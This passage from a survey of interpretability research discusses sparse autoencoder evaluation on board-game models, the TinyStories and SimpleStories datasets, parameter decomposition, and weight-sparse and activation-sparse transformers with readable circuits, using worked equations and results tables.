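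Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that such measures have accumulated without agreement on what a good dictionary is for. They also object to averages that weight every item equally. In the SAEs they examined, which had thousands of items each, the ten most frequently active items typically supplied about 8% of the total activation. The items that contributed most tended to be less interpretable and to duplicate each other more. Coverage has a related limitation because it counts only the best item for each property. In chess, at most 768 of a dictionary's 8,192 items can affect the score for piece positions, and the rest could be meaningless without changing that score.

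### Crowded boards and sparse text

Sparse autoencoders might rank differently on board-game models and language models even if the benchmarks for both were perfect, because board positions and text differ in how many features are present at once. After 30 moves of Othello there are 34 discs on the board, so 34 "mine" or "yours" features are present at once, in addition to those for empty squares and legal moves. Most features of text, such as Arabic script, are absent most of the time.

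In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained their own small Othello network, with a residual stream 128 numbers wide. They then trained a dictionary of 1,024 items on the output of each attention and MLP block. In the later MLP blocks, the average number of active items was close to 128. They compare this with Anthropic's one-layer language model, where 10 to 20 items were typically active for a 512-wide layer. Relative to width, the later Othello MLP blocks had 25 to 50 times as many active items.

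Part of that gap probably comes from how He and colleagues trained their SAEs. They suspect that their sparsity penalty was too weak, and about three-quarters of the items in each dictionary were dead. Nearly half of the roughly 250 live items were active at once in the densest layers. But the SAE from the early search for single squares also had about 120 active items for a 512-wide network, several times as many as the one-layer language model. The exact ratio is uncertain, but Othello seems to be much denser.

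Density matters because SAEs rely on the assumption that few features are present at a time. Take two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, each present independently with probability $q$. A dictionary with one item for each has an average penalty of $2q\lambda$. Another dictionary could have three items, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. The joint item needs a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, so the average penalty is

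$$\lambda\left[2q(1-q)+\sqrt2\,q^2\right]\approx\lambda\left(2q-0.59q^2\right).$$

Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with the joint item lowers the penalty by a fraction of about $0.29q$. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the reduction is 0.3%, so the penalty barely favors adding a third item. If each is present half the time, the reduction is 15%. Dense features therefore push an SAE towards combinations even when the network represents every square separately. The crowded board may partly explain the low coverage on Othello. If so, the same SAE design would separate the features of text better than its Othello coverage suggests.

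Sparsity settings that suit language can cause the same problem. *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 active items as a reasonable compromise, and researchers often study SAEs with as few as 20. An SAE limited to 20 active items can't have a separate one for every disc once an Othello game has passed its sixteenth move. A design could therefore do best on Othello because it handles many features at once, even if this doesn't help on text, and a design that does badly on Othello might still be the better choice for a language model.

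Rare chess properties are probably a better guide to how SAEs perform on language models than the contents of squares are. The best SAE detected available en passant captures, which are rare, almost as well as a linear probe did. Ranking SAEs on many such properties would test them under conditions closer to those they were designed for, and a program could still check every answer.

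## Small language models trained on children's stories

Board-game models have a reference answer, but they don't involve grammar or vocabulary. Small language models trained on ordinary text do, but they write badly. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, note that models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. They asked whether writing coherent English requires a large network, or whether the problem is the breadth of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn facts about thousands of subjects along with the grammar. So they kept the grammar but narrowed the range of subjects in the training text.

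### How the stories were made and graded

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Because these models otherwise produce very repetitive stories, each prompt asked for a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, along with random features such as dialogue or a bad ending. For example, a prompt asking for "thunder", "decorate", "ancient" and a bad ending produced a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder brings the roof down. In a second version of the dataset, each story follows a set of instructions, such as a summary or a list of words to include.

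Eldan and Li released models with between 1 and 33 million parameters, some with only one or two layers. They wrote about 50 story beginnings, many of which break off in mid-sentence, and had each model complete each one ten times. Because a story has no single correct ending, they had GPT-4 grade the completions out of ten, as if a pupil had written them.

GPT-2 with 774 million parameters scored 6.4 for grammar and 6.0 for consistency with the story's beginning. A story model with 8 layers and a width of 256 scored 7.7 and 8.0. The comparison favours the story models, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages and GPT-4, which graded the stories, may give higher scores to stories that resemble its own. But it shows that a very small network can write coherent English if the subject matter is narrow enough.

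### Width against depth

Eldan and Li suggest that factual knowledge depends more on a network's width, and keeping track of the story more on its number of layers. Their most direct evidence comes from only nine factual prompts and six that tested context, with one completion per prompt from each model. A one-layer network got some facts right but failed every context prompt, while an eight-layer network of width 64 failed the factual prompts but succeeded on several context prompts. However, the one-layer network had about 20 times as many parameters, so the two differed greatly in size as well as shape.

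The GPT-4 marks allow a fairer comparison because Eldan and Li's results include several pairs of models in which one has half the width and four times as many layers as the other. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so both models in each pair have the same total number of parameters in their layers.

| Layers and width | Parameters in the layers | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
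|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 128 | 1.6 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 6.87 |
| 2 layers, width 256 | 1.6 million | 7.50 | 7.20 | 7.23 |
| 8 layers, width 256 | 6.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.92 |
| 2 layers, width 512 | 6.3 million | 7.72 | 7.90 | 7.76 |
| 4 layers, width 512 | 12.6 million | 8.35 | 8.50 | 8.34 |
| 1 layer, width 1,024 | 12.6 million | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.09 |

Models with only one layer do much worse, especially at following instructions. At width 768, adding a second layer raises the instruction score from 5.81 to 7.97, while ten more layers raise it only to 8.23. This makes sense, because attention in the first layer can only look up individual words, whereas attention in the second can use what the first layer has computed about them. Beyond two layers, these scores give little reason to prefer depth to width.

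### Attention heads and neurons

Eldan and Li had a one-layer model with 16 attention heads continue a story in which Tom helps Lucy look for a banana. Several heads attend to words a fixed distance back, with a different distance for each head. Others seem to respond to meaning. In one head, "the" and "a" attend to "banana", in another they attend to "park", and in a third, most words attend to the names Tom and Lucy. This division seems sensible, since nearby words are often enough to predict a comma, while the next noun depends on what the story is about. But the "the" in "the park" also attends to "banana" in the first of these heads, so that head's pattern alone doesn't explain why the model wrote "park".

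They also listed the words that most strongly activate individual neurons in a model with 1 million parameters. The first two neurons in its second-to-last layer respond to pronouns that are the subject of a sentence and to action verbs. The neuron with the highest activation anywhere in the model responds where a story introduces its main character. For comparison, they looked at two neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found no apparent role for either.

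Eldan and Li call this preliminary evidence that smaller models are more interpretable, but it is weak even as preliminary evidence. They examined only a few neurons, using about 8,000 tokens of children's stories, which could not show whether a GPT-2 XL neuron responds to legal language or computer code. They also looked only at the strongest activations, which can mislead, and they didn't intervene on any of the heads or neurons.

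### SimpleStories

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, set out to fix several faults in TinyStories. TinyStories is formulaic, with "once upon a time" in 59% of its stories. It has no labels for what each story is about, and it contains duplicates, stray characters from encoding errors and some graphic violence. Their replacement has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specifies a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric) and a narrative feature (inner monologue). It also specifies the part of speech and initial letter of the first word, to stop the stories from all opening the same way.

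These specifications also serve as labels, which give researchers something like a reference answer. The labels are much less reliable than an Othello board because they record what the prompt asked for, and the story may not match the prompt. When Finke and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recover the labels from 200 stories, it chose the right topic from a list of 48 for 49% of the stories, the right theme for 22.5%, and the right style for 14.5%. Some of the wrong answers must be close to the label, since the list of topics includes both "outer space" and "space exploration".

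Linear probes on all but the smallest of the models recovered the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did. The probes had the advantage of training on about 250,000 labelled stories, while GPT-4o-mini was given no examples. A more informative comparison is with a control model with random weights. Probes on that model reached only about 40% of the best accuracy, so training had made the labels easier for probes to recover.

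The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters and 4 to 12 layers, and each trains in 12 hours or less on one A100 chip. These parameter counts include the embeddings, but the counts in the TinyStories models' names don't, so TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in total. The SimpleStories models still score higher than the TinyStories models with a GPT-based judge, but much of the improvement comes from a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When Finke and colleagues replaced GPT-2's tokenizer with their own and kept the architecture and stories the same, the coherence score rose by 27 points out of 100. They didn't make a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so it's unclear how much the better stories contributed.

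### What story models lack

Models trained on children's stories learn very little about the world. When prompted for the language people speak in France, one 28-million-parameter TinyStories model produced "English" and the one-layer model produced "Spanish". The stories also give them few long-range connections to learn, since a TinyStories story averages 175 words and the models can process at most 512 tokens at once. Rare words are scarce by design, and the SimpleStories tokenizer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, compared with 50,257 for GPT-2's. Neither family went through post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, although TinyStories does include instructions as part of the text to predict.

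The gaps in these models' training data limit which findings could transfer to models trained on more varied text. Anthropic's one-layer language model had features for Arabic script, DNA and base64, but training on children's stories alone gives a model no examples from which to learn them. A model trained only on stories may also rely less on superposition because it has fewer rare features to store.

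Another objection is that text written by a language model is too regular to stand in for human text. The regularity of TinyStories does show up in the weights of models trained on it. Finke and colleagues trained one-layer models on TinyStories and SimpleStories, using a type of MLP that lets researchers calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token promotes each other token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest of about 10 million connections runs from the start of a text to "once", and stray characters from an encoding error account for 6–10% of the unusually strong connections. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all the strongest connections join pieces of a single word, such as "pumpk" and "ins". Researchers who interpret a TinyStories model may therefore be explaining patterns in GPT-3.5's writing and the effects of an encoding error.

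SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories but still repetitive. "Took a deep breath" appears in 7.5% of its stories, and 89% contain at least one of the hundred most common six-word grammatical patterns, compared with 100% for TinyStories. Finke and colleagues compared two machine-written datasets, so their figures don't show how either differs from human writing, and children's books by human authors are repetitive too.

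The models don't simply recite their training stories. When Eldan and Li gave them the first 40% of each of 100 training stories, most of the completions were very different from the originals, and most of the four- and five-word sequences in the completions appeared nowhere in the training data. But Eldan and Li couldn't rule out that the models reuse familiar plots with new details. The objection holds for TinyStories and is still open for SimpleStories. Settling it would require models of the same size trained on simple text written by people.

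### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Dan Braun, who helped create SimpleStories, also works on parameter decomposition, a method that needs small but realistic language models as its next step after toy networks. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into features, but it doesn't show how the network computes them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives the example of a "Paris feature". Knowing that a model has one is less useful than knowing how the model builds it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, which determine how the network computes its features.

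Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. For example, the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions has a weight matrix with five columns, one for each feature. If only the first feature is active, the other four columns multiply zeros and could be deleted without changing the result. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each containing one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere.

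Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the few parts that matter most and trains those parts to reproduce the original output. On the five-feature toy network, it found parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too short. The method has serious practical problems, because every part is as large as the whole network and the researchers have to guess how many parts an average input needs.

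Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. They split each weight matrix $W$ into pieces of the form $U_cV_c^\top$, where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Such a piece measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is in the incoming activations and writes that amount of the direction $U_c$. For each input $x$, a small network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each piece on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then shrinks the less important pieces by random amounts:

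$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top,\qquad m_c\ \text{drawn uniformly between}\ g_c\ \text{and}\ 1.$$

A piece with $g_c=1$ stays whole, and one with $g_c=0$ may shrink by any amount. Leaving out an extra term that masks one layer at a time, training minimises

$$\frac1N\Big\lVert W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x\mid W'),\,f(x\mid W)\big)+\gamma\sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. $N$ is the number of parameters. The second term measures how much the shrinking changes the network's output $f$, and the third rewards marking pieces as unimportant.

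The random amounts matter because pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only deleted them together could classify both as unimportant. Shrinking them by random amounts nearly always upsets the balance, which shows that the network is using them.

### From toys to a language model

On the five-feature toy, the stochastic method recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the toy harder by inserting a matrix that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. Methods that split activations can keep dividing such a step into finer and finer features. The stochastic method correctly found five pieces for the original matrix and two for the new one, while the attribution-based method failed.

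Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods found 100 parts in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix that reads from the neurons, the earlier method found about 100 separate parts, while the newer one found 50 that work together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer result is correct, but they hadn't known beforehand which to expect, so even a toy network built for testing may lack a full reference answer. The newer method also split this matrix into roughly 100 parts when the researchers set the penalty on importance too high. They could tell the setting was wrong because the parts reproduced the network's output less well.

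*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) was the first paper to decompose a full language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, instead of on stories. The paper's new version of the method also searches for the combination of shrunken pieces that does the most damage. It split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 are needed for an average token.

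| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Keeping only the supposedly necessary pieces raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The pieces therefore capture much of what the model does but miss a good deal of what it learned late in training.

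The search for damaging combinations is a harder test. It changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps, and by 25 after 160 steps. Deleting all the decomposed weights changes them by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but these results show that some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

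They also compared their pieces with transcoders, which are related to SAEs. With the same number of active parts, the pieces preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective. As a demonstration, they edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emoticons.

The Pile model has almost the same shape as TinyStories-33M, which also has four layers and a width of 768. Decomposing both would show how much simpler a network becomes when it is trained only on stories. Larger models are harder to decompose because this takes vast amounts of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use less compute by looking only for the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large part. In one test, they extracted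 a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages.

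## Language models trained to have readable circuits

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition try to untangle a network after it has been trained. Researchers can also train a network to predict text or code under a constraint that should make its neurons and weights easier to interpret. The constraint can be weight sparsity, which sets most of the network's weights to zero, or activation sparsity, which allows only a few neurons to be active at a time.

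### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code that GPT-4 models had written. Following TinyStories, they made part of this code especially simple and repetitive. Each network starts out dense, with nearly all its weights nonzero. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

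A neuron in a dense network can write a feature as a mixture of hundreds of residual-stream dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Limiting each neuron to a few connections restricts how many channels it can write to, which favors giving each feature a few channels of its own.

To measure whether this worked, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they pruned the model, removing as many parts as possible while keeping it able to do the task. They froze each removed part at its average activation. The pruning procedure learns which parts to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of parts kept. The final circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, at which the correct token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

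Circuits in the sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Making a model sparser without changing its total size shrinks the circuits further but worsens its predictions. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves its predictions.

### Closing quotation marks and counting brackets

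In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, while its query $q$ is constant. If $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the two signals at token $j$, the head's output is

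$$o=\sum_j \frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}}\,v_j.$$

Suppose $qk_j$ is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The mark then receives $e^5/(e^5+9)\approx 94\%$ of the attention. If $v_j$ is $+1$ at a double mark, $-1$ at a single mark and 0 at the other tokens, the output is about $+0.94$ or $-0.94$, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think a researcher could have found the circuit by following connections, without having a task in mind. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its main channels have 283 connections, and other parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

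The researchers used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. With $b$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the average is proportional to $b/n$, and a second head treats a high value as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore process a long nested list as if it were flat. When the researchers tried such lists on the full, unpruned model, it failed to predict the double bracket.

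### Whether the pruned circuits are real

Pruning can also find circuits that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on SimpleStories and reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

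Drori then invented a nonsense task. Each prompt began a sentence about a named character, which the model would normally continue with "he" or "she". The "correct" answers were instead "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Learning this rule would not help a model predict ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task.

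Another test shows that a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong method. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because the pronoun refers to Leo. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori pruned one model on such opposite-gender sentences 100 times from different random starts. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was still right 81% of the time.

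Normalisation helps explain how so few nodes can be enough. Before computing the final logits, the network divides the residual stream by its size. Removing most of the nodes makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies what is left and can turn a weak push towards the right token into a strong one. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

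Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. They also checked that removing only the circuit ruins the model's performance, and they tested three circuits by hand, so the quotation circuit is well supported. The 16-fold figure is harder to interpret because it measures how few parts can be made to do a task, and the model may use more. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

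### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether it is possible to briefly describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on. They did this without pruning or needing to choose a task.

Researchers removed one weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those places to write up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function. For example, one weight in the code model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

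To score a description $f$, the researchers first measured how much the loss rises when the weight is missing everywhere. Call this rise $\Delta$. They then restored the weight only where the description applies and measured the rise that remained, $E_f$. Finally, they restored it only where the description doesn't apply, which leaves a rise of $E_{\neg f}$. The score is

$$\min\left(1-\frac{E_f}{\Delta},\ \frac{E_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right).$$

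A good description makes $E_f$ small and leaves $E_{\neg f}$ close to $\Delta$. If $E_f$ is 10% of $\Delta$ and $E_{\neg f}$ is 80%, the score is the smaller of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and $0.8$, so it is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of all tokens is disqualified.

The researchers applied this test to MLP weights from four models: one of Gao and colleagues' code models, a sparse and a dense SimpleStories model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the original Pythia suite.

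| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows why the researchers needed fresh text and dense controls. Without them, one Pythia weight in eight would have seemed to have a simple role. The best comparison is between the two SimpleStories models, which share an architecture and training data, because Pythia-70M differs from the sparse models in data and design as well as density. By the strictest test, the sparse SimpleStories model has about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one.

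Dense models are bound to score poorly on this test, though. If a network spreads each computation over thousands of weights, removing one weight changes very little, so there is almost no effect for a description to explain. The low scores show that single weights are the wrong units for interpreting a dense model, but other units might still work.

Even in the code model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound, because their descriptions mostly depend on the current token or its neighbours and can't easily express ideas like "inside an open string". The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

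### Limiting the number of active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted the neurons instead of the weights. Their model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and they trained it on TinyStories. In each layer, the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. The main version has 8,192 neurons per layer and $K=8$. The MLP's output at each token is therefore a weighted sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, and anyone can look up which eight. This complete list of the parts that each MLP used serves as a reference answer.

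The list is useful only if its parts are interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons from the sparse model and predict from the descriptions when they would activate. It was right 86.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide MLPs, so the improvement comes mainly from the sparsity. Such scores can be high for trivial reasons, as they were for SAEs on a random network, but the researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific role for each. For example, one neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

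The researchers then looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When the researchers set all but eleven MLP neurons to zero, the probability was still about 94%. Setting just those eleven to zero lowered it to about 19%. Some of the eleven respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to hunger or to a named character, and those in later layers promote verbs and finally "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

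They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Across all 16, the median circuit that kept at least 95% of the original probability had 12 neurons, and only one prompt needed more than 50. Some of these circuits are far from a complete explanation. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves about 90% of the word's probability, so the model must have other ways to predict it. The circuits also include the attention heads without explaining them, and the doubts Drori raised apply to setting neurons to zero here too.

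### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

With a list of true parts, researchers can test whether an interpretability method finds them. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network with few active neurons that learns to imitate an MLP. If $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ its output, the two methods minimise (leaving out offsets)

$$\text{SAE: } \lVert y-W_{\text{dec}}\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y)\rVert^2,\qquad
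\text{transcoder: } \lVert y-W_{\text{out}}\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\rVert^2.$$

Unlike the SAE, the transcoder does not receive the MLP's output as input, so it has to learn which parts of the MLP respond to $x$ as well as what each part adds.

The researchers trained the transcoder and the SAE on the model's middle layer, each with 8,192 dictionary items and eight active at a time, matching the MLP. Both methods could therefore represent the true parts exactly. For each column of $V_{\text{out}}$, the researchers found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. A dictionary of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because with so many directions one is bound to lie fairly close to any given vector.

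The transcoder also had the smaller reconstruction error, 1.0% of the output's variance against 3.8% for the SAE. The SAE's result fits an earlier finding by Korznikov and a different group of co-authors that SAEs reconstructed synthetic activations fairly well from the wrong features. Many sets of directions can reproduce the same outputs, but a transcoder is more constrained because its parts must also activate on the right inputs.

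The transcoder may have had an unfair advantage, since it has the same formula as the MLP it was imitating. Korznikov and colleagues report that transcoders still won when they had 4 or 16 active items instead of 8, or used different rules for choosing them. With 4 active items, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. This rules out that the transcoder won only because its formula matched exactly. But all the versions are wide one-layer networks with few active neurons, as is the MLP they imitate. An ordinary MLP has no such list of parts, so the result doesn't show that transcoders would recover more of what it computes.

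The same experiment gives another reason not to trust the ranking too far. The Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, did best on Gemma 2 in *SAEBench* but scored only 0.365 here, below the ordinary TopK version, so the two tests support opposite choices of SAE design. The Matryoshka SAE may be at a disadvantage here because it looks for features arranged from general to specific, and nothing in the Sparse Transformer's training arranges its neurons that way. Alternatively, the *SAEBench* measures may have overrated it.

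### Do ordinary models resemble the sparse ones?

A method can do well on a readable model just because it shares the assumptions used to build the model. How much this matters depends on whether ordinary dense models work similarly inside.

Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly. The losses of the sparse and dense models correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. This is weak evidence that the models work in similar ways, since any two competent models will predict a closing bracket better than a misspelt name. A more interesting result is that the long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may average over brackets too, though long lists could also cause their errors for some other reason.

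The most direct test uses bridges, which are small networks that translate activations between an already trained dense model and a sparse model trained to match it. Each attention and MLP block has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids, which pass activations from the earlier blocks of one model through a bridge to the later blocks of the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions.

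The researchers could then edit the dense model through the sparse one. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they calculated the change that would make the channel for quotation mark type take the value it has after a single mark. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True", from lines such as "return True". This raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less sharply.

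Bridges connect a readable channel in the sparse model to something that a dense model uses. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary because they cover two tasks on one small, four-layer dense model. The edits don't show that the dense model calculates the type of quotation mark in the same steps as the sparse model. A linear probe might have found an equally good direction for the edit without any sparse model.

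Korznikov and colleagues instead compressed a sparse MLP into a dense one. They used distillation, training a "student" MLP with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the 8,192-neuron MLP in the Sparse Transformer's middle layer. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 student neurons typically accounted for 80% of the student's average activation. Each student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. The second number roughly follows from the first, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as student neurons, and $20\times 8=160$.

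One student neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that predicts body parts after "own" and one that predicts time expressions after "upon". A student neuron's weight vector also resembled the average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighted by each one's share in the student neuron. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

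The superposition hypothesis predicts this result, and the features were learned from stories instead of chosen by an experimenter. The experiment shows that compressing a sparse network into a dense one produces neurons that respond to unrelated things. But no one knows whether there is a sparse network for ordinary models to approximate, as there was for the student, so the experiment can't show that their neurons arose in this way.

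### The price of a readable model

If developers could build powerful models to be readable, it would no longer matter whether readable models resemble ordinary ones. Weight-sparse models currently require too much compute for this. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use, as dense models of the same ability. Hardware accounts for part of the gap. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can handle scattered ones. Barez and colleagues list keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside, but one worth accepting because the circuits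 are so clean.

Limiting active neurons looks cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different MLP widths and values of $K$, and found that the loss roughly follows

$$\mathcal L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP $8^{0.4}\approx 2.3$ times as wide makes up for it. Going all the way from a dense model costs more. The main Sparse Transformer has eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model that matches its loss.

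The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss across the 35 models, but they all have five layers and were trained with the same seed on the same children's stories. In the widest, sparsest model, 23% of the neurons were almost never active, a problem also seen in SAEs. The fit suggests that a larger model of this kind may be practical to train, which is a good reason to train one, but it doesn't show whether the larger model's neurons would still be readable or would resemble those of a dense model.

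OpenAI also hopes to skip the special training, and its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways forward. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models already form as sparse a set of features as SAEs produce. If so, ordinary models are less tangled than the case for sparse training assumes. But a small circuit is still hard to understand if each of its neurons responds to several unrelated things, and GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of dense neurons did only a little better than guessing.

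*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) brings weight sparsity to an already trained model by approximating a dense weight matrix $W$ as the product $AB$ of two sparse ones. Each column of $A$ reads from a few channels, and the matching row of $B$ writes to a few others, so each pair can serve as one part of a circuit. Compared with transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well, these pairs gave circuits with fewer connections and took less than 1% as much data to fit. The method worked on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but in that model the researchers replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to fine-tune the remaining nonzero values because small errors from the individual replacements added up.

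## Induction heads: from two-layer models to the Pythia suite

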